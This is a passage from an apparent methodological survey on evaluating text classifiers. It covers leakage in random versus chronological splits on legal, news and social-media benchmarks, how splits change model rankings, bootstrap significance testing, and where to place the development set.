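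The Swiss split also changed the mix of cases. Insurance law accounts for 7,625 of the 49,882 German-language decisions, but none of them is in the test set, where a random split would have put about 1,500. Niklaus and colleagues identify the area of law from the chamber that heard the case, so the gap may only reflect a reorganization of the court's chambers. The best German model's macro-F1 was about 70 on the development set and 68.5 on the test set, and it fell by only about 2% over the four test years. Niklaus and colleagues didn't run a random split, so it is unknown how much one would inflate scores on this benchmark.

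### What LEDGAR contains

Companies that report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must file their important contracts, such as employment and shareholder agreements, in a public database called EDGAR. Tuggener, von Däniken and colleagues (2020), in *LEDGAR*, collected 117,578 of these contracts from 2016 to 2019. Their program labeled clauses by finding paragraphs that begin with a bold or underlined heading, such as "Governing Law", and using the heading as the label for the text after it. The cleaned dataset has 846,274 clauses from 60,540 contracts, with 12,608 different labels.

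For their experiments, they chose subsets, such as the clauses with the 13 most common labels, and split each one at random into 70% training, 10% development and 20% test. They assigned clauses individually, so clauses from the same contract could land in different sets. If a contract has n clauses in the data, the probability that at least one of the others is in the training set when one is in the test set is

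1 − 0.3ⁿ⁻¹.

For three clauses this is 0.91. For 13, the average in LEDGAR, it is above 0.999999.

LexGLUE uses 80,000 clauses with the 100 most common labels and splits them by year into training, development and test sets. All the clauses in a filing have the same date, so the split also keeps each contract in one set, unless a company files the same contract again in a later year.

Later researchers have not always kept the split by date. *An Efficient Active Learning Pipeline for Legal Text Classification* (2022) uses the five most common labels and repeats the random 70/10/20 split. *Contrast Is All You Need* (2023) starts from 60,000 clauses with 100 labels, which matches LexGLUE's training set, and draws about 2,500 of them at random for testing, so its test clauses would come from the same two years as its training clauses. In *Graph-based Keyword Planning for Legal Clause Generation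 from Topics* (2023), Joshi, Balaji and colleagues went back to the full collection and assigned whole contracts to the sets, 85% for training, 5% for development and 10% for testing. Two papers that report results on LEDGAR may therefore have tested different things.

### Why a date doesn't separate templates

Lawyers usually write a contract by adapting an earlier agreement or a template to the deal. In *The Extent of Repetition in Contract Language*, Simonson (2019) found that sentences in contracts are about 20% more similar to one another than sentences in other collections of English, and that contracts have a fifth as many words that occur only once.

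Lawyers copy many clauses from one contract to another. When Tuggener and colleagues removed duplicates from LEDGAR, the collection shrank from 1,850,284 clauses to 1,081,177, so 42% were copies of a clause they kept. Of the 72,605 contracts, 8,811 had no clauses left, and companies may have filed some of these twice. Clauses that differ only in a company name or the choice of state would still be in the data.

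Joshi and colleagues tested a baseline that shows how similar the remaining clauses are across contracts. It searches the training contracts for the clause that best matches up to ten keywords from the target clause and returns it unchanged. It scored 40.7 on BLEU, which measures overlap in word sequences with the correct text on a scale of 0 to 100. A fine-tuned GPT-2, which wrote a new clause from the same keywords, scored 39.2, and the best model scored 49.0. Copying a clause from another contract thus worked about as well as one of the trained generators, even though no contract was in both the training and test sets.

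A severability clause keeps the rest of a contract valid if a court strikes out one part. Lawyers have little reason to reword it, so a clause from 2019 can be nearly the same as one from 2016. LexGLUE puts the 2016 clause in the training set and the 2019 clause in the test set, so a model can be tested on a clause nearly identical to one it was trained on.

It is debatable whether this counts as leakage. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for sorting scanned documents by type, counts two forms filled in from the same template as duplicates, partly because the shared layout identifies the type. A model trained on one form has therefore already seen what it needs to classify the other. The same applies to contract clauses, because the standard wording identifies the topic and the names and amounts don't matter. But next year's contracts will also reuse this year's templates,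 so near-duplicates belong in the test set if a firm wants to know how well a classifier will do on its own future contracts. They mislead only if the firm takes the score as evidence that the classifier can handle unfamiliar drafting.

LEDGAR may even be too hard by that standard, because Tuggener and colleagues removed duplicate clauses across all four years. A firm sorting new contracts would see many exact copies of earlier clauses and probably classify most of them correctly.

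### Splitting by contract, company or template

To test a classifier on unfamiliar drafting, researchers have to control where the clauses come from as well as when lawyers wrote them. They can group the clauses in several ways, each of which leaves a different kind of overlap between the splits.

| Split by | What stays together in one set | What can still be in both training and test sets |
|---|---|---|
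| Contract | All clauses of one agreement | Other agreements of the same company, and shared templates |
| Company | All agreements filed by one company | Templates that lawyers reuse for other clients |
| Template | All clauses with nearly the same wording | Other clauses from the same company or year |
| Date | All clauses from one period | Companies and templates present in both periods |

LEDGAR can be split by company because the data gives each contract's path in EDGAR. The example path that Tuggener and colleagues print includes the company's number and a filing number containing the year. Splitting by template is harder because no field records which template a lawyer used. A researcher would have to group clauses by similarity, and these groups can become very large. If clause A resembles B and B resembles C, all three belong together, so most severability clauses could end up in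 one group. The test set would then contain nearly all of them or almost none.

The company also matters because LEDGAR's labels come from the drafters' own headings. Tuggener and colleagues found labels that seem to mean the same thing, such as "withholding taxes" and "tax withholding". A model that has learned one company's style from the training set can predict which heading that company uses, which would raise its score without making it better at recognizing the topic.

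Hendel (2026), in *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, measured how much overlap survives a date split, using records of hard drives, mortgages and other things that appear repeatedly in the data. After a cut at the date by which 80% of the records had been made, 95% of the drives and 75% of the loans had records on both sides. Hendel then scored models on the same test records after training them with or without other records of the same drives or loans, keeping the training sets equal in size. Including those records raised the AUC by the following amounts:

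| Test records | Hard drives | Mortgages |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen without regard to date | 0.045 | 0.061 |
| All later than the training records | 0.041 | 0.043 |
| Later, with a gap between training and test periods | 0.019 | 0.032 |

Splitting by date alone removed little of the advantage for drives and under a third of it for mortgages, while adding a gap removed about half or more. These figures don't transfer directly to contracts. In Hendel's experiment, every record of a drive that eventually fails has the same label, so recognizing the drive reveals its label. In contracts, recognizing a template often reveals the topic of a clause, but recognizing the company doesn't.

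Tuggener and colleagues also tested their classifiers on non-disclosure agreements from the internet, which three legal professionals had labelled. These agreements come from outside the SEC filings, so they are a closer test of unfamiliar drafting. A logistic regression model scored a micro-F1 of 0.92 on LEDGAR clauses and 0.48 on the outside agreements. The change of drafters explains only part of that drop, because the outside labels apply to sentences instead of paragraphs and some labels with the same name mean different things. Even a model trained on the outside agreements reached only 0.76.

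### Contract benchmarks without a date split

For the contract review dataset *CUAD*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) had law students and lawyers mark 13,101 passages in 510 EDGAR contracts, under 41 categories that lawyers look for. The model has to highlight the same passages. They split the data at random by whole contract, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, so no agreement is in both sets. This avoids one of LEDGAR's original problems. By chance, the test set had no examples of "Price Restrictions", so they left that category out of the results.

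*ACORD* (2025) is more recent but still has no split by date. It tests how well a search system finds useful clauses for a lawyer drafting a contract. Its 114 queries are split at random, with 45% for training, 5% for development and 50% for testing. Each query appears in only one set, but clauses from the same contract can appear in more than one.

### The comparison nobody has published

No published study appears to compare random and chronological splits on LEDGAR, UNFAIR-ToS or CUAD. The closest results are for EU court judgments and legislation, which are not repetitive in the way contracts are. Comparing the original LEDGAR scores with LexGLUE's would not isolate the effect of the split, because the two use different label sets.

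LEDGAR is large enough for an experiment that would answer this question. A researcher could use the clauses from 2019 as a fixed test set and train the same model twice, once on clauses from 2016–2017 and once on a random sample of the other clauses from 2016–2019. Both training sets should have the same number of clauses for each label. The difference between the two scores would measure the effect of the training years.

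The researcher would then repeat both runs with stricter limits on the training data, first excluding clauses from the test contracts, then clauses from the same companies, and finally near-duplicates of the test clauses. If the advantage of the 2016–2019 training set disappeared when the near-duplicates were removed, overlap would be the main cause. If it remained, drift would be the more likely cause. Each exclusion leaves fewer training clauses, so the researcher should cut all the training sets to the size of the smallest. The result also depends on how similar two clauses must be to count as near-duplicates, so the researcher should try several thresholds.

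A simpler alternative to the last rule is to leave the training set unchanged and report separate scores for test clauses with and without a close match in the training set. Pu and colleagues do something similar with human rights judgments, dividing their 2,897 test cases into 1,000 that resemble the earlier cases in structure and 1,897 that do not.

The effect of the training years on LEDGAR would probably be smaller than the inflation on EU laws, because LEDGAR spans only four years and LexGLUE uses only its common labels, while the inflation on EU laws grew with the number of rare labels. Removing near-duplicates could well matter more, as in Gurov's study of software, where keeping lines from the same commit together removed most of the gap.

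The other two datasets, CUAD and UNFAIR-ToS, are harder to use because they are small. CUAD labels each contract's effective date, so a researcher could sort the contracts by date, but there are only 510. Hendrycks and colleagues found that ten times as much training data raised one model's score from 27.6% to 42.6%, so even a modest difference in training size could hide the effect of the dates. A test set of about 100 contracts would also contain few examples of rare categories, and the experiment would need several boundary dates to average out the noise. UNFAIR-ToS has only 50 documents, so the results of a split by date would largely depend on which companies fell on each side.

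### One year ahead or several decades

LEDGAR and SCOTUS both have chronological splits, but they test very different things. LEDGAR's training data ends in 2017 and its test clauses are from 2019, a gap of one to two years. This resembles a firm that trains a classifier and uses it for a year or two before updating it. Contract language has little time to change in that gap. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, took effect in 2018 and may have changed some clauses, but epidemic clauses and most of the move from LIBOR to SOFR came after LEDGAR's last contracts.

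In SCOTUS, the test opinions date from about nine to 34 years after the end of the training data. A classifier would normally be retrained within that time, but the split tests whether the words that marked a case as being about, say, criminal procedure before 1982 still do so a generation later. The single score covers 25 years, so separate scores for each decade would be needed to show whether accuracy fell steadily or dropped after a particular change.

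*Unlocking Legal Knowledge* (2024), a dataset for summarizing Swiss court decisions, combines a long training period with a recent cutoff. Its training decisions date from 1954 to 2021, its development decisions from 2022 and its test decisions from 2023–2024. One reason for this split was to keep the test summaries in line with the court's current style. The drawback is a small test set of 326 decisions, compared with about 20,000 for training.

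For legislation, Santosh and colleagues tested on the fixed sets of UK and EU laws, where the test period starts years after the training data ends, and also ran a rolling evaluation in two-year steps. They argue that a fixed split can mislead if an event such as Brexit or the COVID-19 pandemic affects one side of the boundary more than the other.

*The Material Contracts Corpus* (2025) makes a test over decades possible for contracts as well. It links to 1,038,766 different contract files from EDGAR filings between January 2000 and March 2023. A researcher could train on the first five years and score each later year separately, through the 2008 financial crisis, the pandemic and the end of LIBOR. The main difficulty would be the labels. LEDGAR takes its labels from bold and underlined headings, which older filings may lack, so someone would have to check by hand whether a drop in scores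 in the early or late years comes from the contracts or from the label extraction.

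## Can the split change which model comes out ahead?

If a random split adds 15 points to the scores of two models, the choice between them stays the same. The order changes only when the split inflates the worse model's score more than the better model's, by more than the gap between them.

Suppose model A scores 80 on a random split and 62 on a chronological one, while model B scores 78 and 66. Inflation is 18 points for A and 12 for B, so the random split favours A by 6 points. On later texts B is really 4 points better, and because 6 is more than 4, the random split puts A ahead by 2. With R for the random-split score, C for the chronological one and I for inflation,

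R_A − R_B = (C_A − C_B) + (I_A − I_B), or 2 = −4 + 6.

If B had been 7 points better on later texts, the same inflation would have left it 1 point ahead on the random split too. Two models swap places only when the difference in their inflation is larger than the gap between them. Two models that both lose 40 points therefore keep their order, but a model that loses 5 points can fall behind one that loses 3 if it started less than 2 points ahead.

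### Part-of-speech taggers

The argument about rankings in NLP began with a standard split and had little to do with dates. A part-of-speech tagger labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. Researchers had long compared English taggers on a fixed division of *Wall Street Journal* articles from the Penn Treebank, a hand-labelled collection. Gorman and Bedrick retrained six taggers published between 2000 and 2018, each of which had set a record on that split, and reproduced the published ranking.

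They then made 20 random splits and compared the taggers again using McNemar's test, which uses only the words that one tagger gets right and the other gets wrong. If the taggers are equally good, each should get about half of those words right. They corrected for running the test 20 times, since more tests mean more chances of a false positive. They also repeated everything on OntoNotes, which contains most of the same articles, relabeled by one annotator.

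| Earlier and later tagger | Later tagger's lead on the standard split, in points | Penn Treebank: random splits with a significant lead | OntoNotes: random splits with a significant lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| TnT, Collins | 0.68 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Collins, LAPOS | 0.08 | 20 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| LAPOS, Stanford | 0.13 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Stanford, NLP4J | 0.07 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| NLP4J, Flair | 0.32 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

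Most of the ranking stayed the same on random splits. The exception was the Stanford tagger, which led LAPOS by about 170 words out of 129,654 on the standard split but did worse than LAPOS in 2 of 20 random splits on the Penn Treebank and 14 of 20 on OntoNotes. The small size of that lead doesn't fully explain the reversals, because NLP4J led Stanford by even less on the standard split and stayed ahead on the random ones. Gorman and Bedrick conclude that the Stanford result was overfitted to the standard split, so they call for random splits.

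Søgaard and colleagues found a case where the model that did better on random splits did slightly worse on new text. They tested a tagger with and without a final conditional random field (CRF), a layer that picks the best sequence of labels for the whole sentence instead of labelling each word separately. They scored each version by the share of a random guesser's errors that it avoided. On random splits of the Penn Treebank, the tagger scored 0.962 with the layer and 0.952 without it. On new text, it scored 0.927 with the layer and 0.930 without it. The score fell by 0.035 with the layer and by 0.022 without it, a difference just large enough to reverse the layer's lead of 0.010.

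The new text came from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, so the reversal shows what happens when the source changes, not just the date. The new text was not very different from the old. A simple classifier could tell it from the Penn Treebank's development set with 69% accuracy, compared with 64% for telling that development set from the Treebank's test set. But Søgaard and colleagues concede that differences between annotators could explain their tagging results, and a lead of 0.003 could easily depend on such differences.

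### Models that gain more from a random split

Among studies that split by date, Xue and colleagues show most clearly how much score inflation varies between models. For their share-price task, they combined several ways of turning a news article into numbers with several classifiers, and scored each combination on 10 random splits and one chronological split of the same sizes.

MiniLM and FinBERT in the table are pretrained models, and FinBERT has been adapted to financial text. Here they are not trained further and only convert each headline into a list of numbers. Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. The scores are again Matthews correlation coefficients.

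| Input | Classifier | Random | Chronological | Inflation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBERT, headline | Logistic regression | 0.068 | 0.060 | 0.008 | 1.1 |
| MiniLM, headline | Logistic regression | 0.059 | 0.037 | 0.022 | 1.6 |
| TF-IDF, headline | Random forest | 0.045 | 0.024 | 0.021 | 1.9 |
| TF-IDF, headline and text | Random forest | 0.106 | 0.032 | 0.074 | 3.3 |
| TF-IDF, headline, text and metadata | Random forest | 0.157 | 0.032 | 0.125 | 4.9 |
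| TF-IDF, headline, text and metadata | Gradient boosting | 0.076 | 0.012 | 0.064 | 6.5 |
| FinBERT, headline | Random forest | 0.154 | 0.051 | 0.103 | 3.0 |
| MiniLM, headline | Random forest | 0.178 | 0.033 | 0.145 | 5.4 |

The random forest on MiniLM features scores highest on the random splits, at 0.178 against 0.068 for logistic regression on FinBERT features. When the data is split by date, logistic regression leads, 0.060 to 0.033. Random splitting inflates the random forest's score by 0.145 and logistic regression's by 0.008. The difference, 0.137, is about five times logistic regression's true lead of 0.027.

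A random split can also mislead a researcher about how much each addition improves a model. On the random split, adding the article's text raised the random forest's score from 0.045 to 0.106, and adding 31 pieces of metadata raised it to 0.157. On the chronological split, the text raised the score from 0.024 to 0.032, and the metadata didn't raise it further.

Xue and colleagues conclude that inflation grows with the capacity of the model and the richness of its input, and that fixed FinBERT features suppress it. The second conclusion holds for logistic regression, which had almost no inflation with FinBERT features, but not for a random forest, which had an inflation of 0.103 with the same features. The classifier therefore matters at least as much as the features. A random forest can probably pick out small groups of articles from the same weeks and learn their outcomes, which logistic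 regression can't do as easily because it has only one weight per feature.

The ratios in the last column run from about 1 to 6.5. (Gradient boosting on TF-IDF headlines, which is not in the table, has a ratio of 0.9 because it scored slightly higher on the chronological split.) They are a poor guide to which model gains most from the random split, because dividing by a score close to zero magnifies any error in that score. With 17,279 test articles, the chance error in a score near zero is about 1/√17,279, or 0.008. Adding that much to the chronological score of 0.012 for the gradient boosting model with the highest ratio would cut its ratio from 6.5 to 3.8, but its inflation would only fall from 0.064 to 0.056. Ratios can also put models in the wrong order. Gradient boosting on headlines and text has a higher ratio than the random forest on FinBERT numbers (5.0 against 3.0), but much lower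 inflation (0.029 against 0.103).

The sizes of the sets can also change a model's rank. When Xue and colleagues trained FinBERT itself on the task, it scored 0.174 on random splits with 7,470 test articles, close to the best score in the table. On random splits the same size as the chronological one, with 17,279 test articles, it scored 0.112, behind three of the random forests. On the chronological split it scored 0.064, level with logistic regression on fixed FinBERT features, which takes much less compute.

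### A reversal that may be noise

The simplest classifier's performance dropped least on the financial news, but that pattern doesn't hold for the rumour benchmarks in *It's about Time*. The table shows macro-F1 for logistic regression, BERT and a third model pretrained on social media or web text (BERTweet for English, ERNIE for Chinese). As before, the stratified split sorts rumours and non-rumours by date separately.

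| Collection | Split | Logistic regression | BERT | BERTweet or ERNIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter 15 | Random | 85.0 | 87.9 | 90.4 |
| Twitter 15 | Chronological | 56.4 | 52.9 | 57.4 |
| Twitter 15 | Stratified chronological | 41.4 | 52.8 | 55.2 |
| Twitter 16 | Random | 89.3 | 91.5 | 89.3 |
| Twitter 16 | Stratified chronological | 48.7 | 47.2 | 45.1 |
| PHEME | Random | 80.9 | 84.8 | 85.0 |
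| PHEME | Chronological | 63.9 | 73.7 | 71.6 |
| PHEME | Stratified chronological | 63.5 | 75.7 | 71.0 |
| Weibo | Random | 90.1 | 91.2 | 92.5 |
| Weibo | Stratified chronological | 77.9 | 87.5 | 88.5 |

On Twitter 16, BERT leads logistic regression by 2.2 points on the random split and trails it by 1.5 points on the date split. The order reverses because BERT's inflation is 3.7 points larger, which is more than its lead on the random split. But this is weak evidence that logistic regression is the better model for new rumours. The test set has only 80 posts, so chance alone can move an accuracy near 50% by about 11 points either way. The five runs of logistic regression had a standard deviation of 11.4 points. Both models also score at chance level, so their order doesn't show which is better.

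The same reversal appears on the plain date split of Twitter 15, where logistic regression is 3.5 points ahead of BERT. On the stratified date split of the same posts, BERT is 11.4 points ahead. The ranking depends on which date split the researcher picks, although BERT's score hardly changes between the two.

The paper's text states that BERT-type models significantly outperform logistic regression on date splits in all four benchmarks. Its scores contradict this for Twitter 16 and for the plain date split of Twitter 15, but support it for PHEME and Weibo, which have far more test posts (1,161 and 933). BERT's lead over logistic regression grows from 3.9 points on the random split to 9.8 on the date split for PHEME, and from 1.1 to 9.6 for Weibo. On these two benchmarks, logistic regression gains most from a random split, the opposite of the pattern in the financial news.

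### Where the order holds

A model with a large lead on a random split usually stays ahead on a chronological one. On the vaccine tweets of the Mu collection, BERT with extra pretraining on pandemic text led plain BERT by 12.8 points on the random split and by 15.2 on the chronological one. On the Waseem collection of abusive tweets, the hate-speech model's lead over RoBERTa grew from 4.4 to 8.4 points. In the study of newspaper articles about economic policy, Llama stayed ahead of Longformer, but its lead shrank from 0.87 to 0.09 points.

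*The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* examined model rankings directly, for a task without dates. The models had to cut words in 19 languages into their meaningful parts, such as "avocados" into "avocado" and "s". The researchers trained four models on random splits and scored them first on the held-out part of the same data, then on new words chosen to be as different as possible from the rest.

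| Model | Random split | Deliberately different words | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRF | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Small Transformer | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| LSTM | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Larger Transformer | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.14 |

Every model's score fell a lot, but the drops differ by at most 0.03. That is far too little to overturn the CRF's lead of 0.11, and just enough to erase the small Transformer's lead of 0.03 over the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a word letter by letter. Across all the experiments, the ranking from a random split matched the ranking on the different words in 78.67% of cases. Rankings from adversarial splits, in which the researchers made the original held-out words as different as possible from the training words, matched in 75.79%. This is evidence against the advice of Søgaard and colleagues to prefer adversarial splits when no new text is available,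 although the margin is small and the researchers do not extend the result to other tasks.

Which model does better also depends on how far into the future the models have to predict. Holzinger and Colletti trained models to predict the star rating of Amazon reviews from the text, using a form of squared error in which lower is better. On reviews from the training period, a recurrent network had an error of 0.680 and a simple network that ignores word order had 0.761. Over later years, the error grew by up to 0.128 on average for the recurrent networks and by 0.075 to 0.089 for the simple ones. The recurrent networks still had a slightly lower average error over those years, but the simple networks did better far enough into the future, so tests one year ahead and eight years ahead would favor different models. In the Ukrainian court decisions, XLM-R Base likewise overtook XLM-R Large on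 rulings from much later years.

A model's resistance to drift also seems to depend on the dataset. With its pretrained weights frozen, DeBERTa-v3 lost the least of any model on the Amazon reviews, but on scientific abstracts it lost 6.5 points, while most of the others lost about 3. Holzinger and Colletti averaged over three training runs and did no significance tests, so small differences in their rankings may be due to chance.

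### Evidence from outside text classification

Work on other kinds of data has compared more models on larger test sets. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) used eight industrial tabular datasets, on subjects such as loan defaults and delivery times. For each dataset, they made three splits by time and three random splits of the same sizes, and averaged results over 15 training runs per split. XGBoost, a popular gradient boosting program, was still among the best methods on the splits by time, but its lead over neural networks was smaller than on the random splits for six of the eight datasets. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that XGBoost may exploit information that leaks across time in random splits.

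The split changed which model came out ahead on one of four datasets in *From Leakage to Fidelity* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which compares seven models that predict how far a post, a product or a scientific paper will spread. On citations of physics papers, CasFlow had the lowest error on a random split (1.058, against 1.066 for CasTemp). On a split by time, CasTemp had the lowest error (1.924), CasFlow fell to fifth (2.659), and VNOIP rose from sixth to second. On the other three datasets, CasTemp had the lowest error under both splits, though the ranking below it changed.

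CasTemp is the researchers' own model, so they had a reason to favour a benchmark on which it wins. The two tests also differ in more than the split. In the random version, each item's observation period starts when it first appears, while in the chronological version all items, old and new, share the same calendar periods. This difference in task may account for some of the change in ranking.

*Time to Split* (Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of testing recommenders that predict the next item a user will choose. The usual test holds out each user's last choice, and since users stop at different dates, the training data includes choices made after some of the test items. The other test uses choices made after a single cutoff date. With more than 300 model configurations on eight datasets, the average Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.71, where 1 means the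 same order and −1 means the reverse order. About one pair of models in seven therefore changed order between the two tests.

Part of that disagreement is unrelated to leakage. Two tests with the same cutoff date agreed even less (0.62) when one scored the models on every later choice and the other only on the first choice after the cutoff. The first choice often opens a new session after a long break and is harder to predict. Even with a chronological split, the ranking therefore depends on which choices the researcher tests.

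### How to test a ranking

Before reading anything into a reversal, a researcher should find out whether each lead is larger than chance. The paired bootstrap does this by imitating the choice of test texts:

1. Train both models on the same training set and save their predictions for every test text.
2. Draw as many texts as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some texts appear twice and others not at all.
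3. Score both models on this draw and record the difference.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences.

If the range of score differences between the two models includes zero, the data doesn't settle which model is better. Scoring both models on the same draw of texts matters because some texts are hard for every model, and that shared difficulty cancels out in the difference.

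In an invented test on 80 posts, model A gets 50 right and model B gets 46. Only A is right on 14 posts, only B is right on 10, and both are right or both are wrong on the other 56. A leads by 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −7 to 17. With the same percentages on 5,000 laws, the interval would be about 3.5 to 6.5, and A would clearly be better. These sizes correspond to the Twitter 16 and MultiEURLEX test sets.

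The bootstrap assumes that the texts are independent. If many of them concern the same event or come from the same contract, the range will be too narrow, and the researcher should draw whole events or contracts instead. Xue and colleagues drew whole weeks of news about mergers and acquisitions, because share prices in the same week move together. Their best classifier's score of 0.138 had a range of 0.066 to 0.205.

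To claim that the split reverses the order, a researcher has to show that A leads on the random split and B leads on the chronological one, with a confidence interval for each lead that excludes zero. It isn't enough for one lead to be significant and the other not, because that can happen when the true gap is the same on both splits. The weaker claim that the random split favours A relative to the chronological one requires only that the difference between the two leads be distinguishable from zero. In the example with scores of 80, 78, 62 and 66, that difference is 2 − (−4) = 6 points, the same as the difference in inflation. The researcher can bootstrap it by resampling the two test sets separately.

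Training also adds noise, since the same model gives different scores when trained with different random seeds. On the financial news, DeBERTa-v3 averaged 0.085 on the chronological split, with a standard deviation of 0.044 between runs. A single run could easily have scored above or below the 0.060 of logistic regression on FinBERT numbers. Each model therefore needs several runs, and the bootstrap can include them by picking one run of each model at random for every draw.

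Neither step accounts for the choice of test period, which is one reason Santosh and colleagues also ran a rolling evaluation. Szymański and Gorman (2020) combine many comparisons with a Bayesian method that takes cross-validation results from several datasets and estimates how likely it is that one model beats the other or that the two are practically equivalent. They acknowledge that the estimates hold only if the datasets represent the texts of interest, and Søgaard and colleagues reply that datasets often don't. Applying the same method to a series of later test periods instead of random folds would meet part of that objection.

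With more than a few models, Kendall's τ summarizes how far two splits agree:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs.

Xue and colleagues report scores on both the random and chronological splits for 13 combinations of fixed input and classifier, which form 78 pairs. The two splits rank 55 pairs in the same order and 22 in the opposite order, and one pair is tied on the chronological split, so Kendall's τ is 33/78, or 0.42. For the seven models on the physics citations, τ is 5/21, or 0.24.

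τ needs to be read together with the bootstrap ranges, because it counts a swap between two models 0.001 apart the same as a swap between the best and the worst. It is also too coarse for three models, where it can take only four values. And it gives no special weight to first place, which is the one that matters to someone who will use a single model. In the financial news, the combination that won on the random split came fourth by date.

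## Where should the date boundaries and the development set go?

After reserving the newest texts for the test set, the researcher still has to divide the older texts between training and development. This choice can change the test score, because the development set influences which version of the model is tested.

Much of this influence comes from early stopping. Suppose a classifier is trained for five passes over a set of contract clauses (the numbers are invented). On development clauses from the same years, its F1 after each pass is 70, 76, 79, 81 and 82, so the researcher keeps the model from the fifth pass. On clauses from the following year, its F1 is 61, 66, 67, 65 and 64, so the researcher would keep the model from the third. After the third pass, the model is learning details of the training years that don't help with later clauses.

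Van der Goot points out that researchers make this choice again in every run, unlike their choices of other settings, so the development set becomes part of the training procedure. Tuning adds more choices, such as the learning rate. Chalkidis and Søgaard trained each model three times with different random seeds and reported the test score of the run that did best on the development set.

### Three placements on a timeline

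Suppose a law firm has clauses from 2013 to 2022 for building a classifier, and its test clauses come from 2023 and 2024.

| Development set | 2013–2020 | 2021–2022 | 2023–2024 | What the firm gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, within the training period | Training, with a tenth for development | Training, with a tenth for development | Test | A development score that measures performance on later clauses |
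| Just after the training period | Training | Development | Test | The newest two years of training data |
| Just before the test period, with a refit | Training | Development, then training | Test | A check on the final model before the test |

A random development set lets the model train on clauses up to the end of 2022. But the development clauses come from the same years as the training clauses and may include near-duplicates of them, so a version of the model that has memorized wording can score higher.

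A development set from 2021 and 2022 is closer to the real task, although it can still be too easy. In MultiEURLEX, performance fell further between the development and test laws. The main drawback is that the newest clauses, which are probably the most useful, don't go into training. Classifiers trained on the recent half of a legal collection did better than those trained on the old half.

Refitting lets the model train on the newest clauses too. The firm chooses its settings with the 2021–2022 clauses, then trains again from the start on everything up to 2022. The final run has no development set for deciding when to stop, so the firm has to reuse the number of training passes that worked best before.

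Gusak and colleagues measured this trade-off for recommenders, always using a test set from a later period. They compared a date-ordered development set with one made of the earlier histories of 1,024 randomly chosen users. Scores on the date-ordered set agreed more closely with test scores, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.79, against 0.74 for the random users. Yet without a refit, the models chosen with the random users did better on the test, because they had trained on more recent choices. Refitting helped the date-ordered approach most, raising one model's ranking score on beauty product reviews from 0.022 to 0.040.

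### When a random development set did better

Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, found that choosing the development set at random, rather than by date as TabReD does, improved test performance by an average of 2.17% across eleven methods. They used the eight TabReD datasets, kept the test sets later than all other rows and changed only how the earlier rows were divided. This doesn't contradict the evidence on inflated scores, because no row from the test period enters the training set.

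They trace the result to two causes and tested each on three types of neural network:

- **Training lag** is the time between the training data and the test period. Moving the training data up to the test period, with the same development and test sets, improved performance by 1.62%.
- **Validation bias** is the difference between how far the development set and the test set lie from the training data. Reducing it improved performance by 0.59%.

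Cai and Ye then designed a date-ordered division that reduces both. It takes the development set from the oldest data and trains on everything after that, up to the test period. It assumes that the data changes about as much over a given interval backwards as forwards. The average improvement was 2.18%. The standard deviation of the scores was 16.7% higher than with TabReD's division, while the random division raised it by 154%.

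The two averages are the same, since the published figures for the eleven methods add up to the same total. The gap in stability is real but smaller than it looks. Three tree-based methods account for most of the 154%, and for the median method the increase is 75% with the random split and 9% with the revised one. The random figure also covers three different splits with 15 training runs each, so it includes variation between splits that a single fixed split can't have.

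The gains are also concentrated in a few datasets. For ModernNCA, a network that predicts from similar training rows, the random division improved results by 9.3% on predicting who will redeem a shopping offer and by 9.0% on predicting Russian house prices. On the other six datasets, the change was between −1.0% and 1.4%. For a plain neural network, more than half of the 3.50% gain from the revised division comes from the loan default dataset, where its AUC rose from 0.47, slightly worse than random guessing (0.50), to 0.55.

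### How far this carries over to text

The finding about training lag probably carries over, because it agrees with the comparisons of old and recent training halves. The case for a random development set is weaker, because near-duplicates are common in posts and clauses. A development set drawn from the oldest texts would suit legislation badly. In the EU collection, it would consist of laws from 1958 onwards, whose topics have little in common with those of 2012, and the change between 1958 and 1970 may not resemble the change after 2010.

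No published study appears to compare these placements on dated text with the test set fixed. Until one does, a date-ordered development set followed by a refit that includes it is the safer choice for text, because it gives both a realistic development score and recent training data. A researcher who can't train the model twice could reasonably use a random development set for early stopping, but shouldn't report its score as a forecast of performance on later text.

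### Separate data for stopping

A score on the data used to decide when to stop training tends to be too high, so van der Goot proposes a fourth part, the tune set, used only for that decision. The development set is then used to compare model versions and study their mistakes, and the test set is used to confirm the result.

He tried this on sentences in nine languages with two parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. He split the last 3,000 sentences of each collection into tune, development and test sets of 1,000 each. He did not shuffle them, because many of the collections are in date order. In the comparison run without a tune set, the 1,000 tune sentences went into training.

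The extra set often changed which settings came out best, but it always changed the test score by less than 0.8 points, and none of the differences was significant. The paper's conclusion mentions a clear improvement for one parser, but its scores don't support this. In an addendum, van der Goot repeated the test with at most 2,000 training sentences and again reported no significant difference. Two of the differences in the addendum, 9.3 points for Chinese and 4.7 for Russian, are so large for 1,000 test sentences that they may be misprints.

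In a chronological split, adding a tune set moves the training data even further from the test period. Van der Goot proposes returning the tune set to the training data for the final run and using the development set to decide when to stop training. This recovers part of the lost text, but the development texts stay out of training unless the researcher fixes the number of passes and retrains on everything.

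### Why one boundary can mislead

Even with a well-placed development set, a single boundary date gives only one measurement, which an unusual event can distort, as Santosh and colleagues warn. For example, if a test set of British laws begins in early 2020, many of them will concern quarantine and business closures. A model would score badly on those laws, and the score would be a poor guide to how it would do on the laws of an ordinary year.

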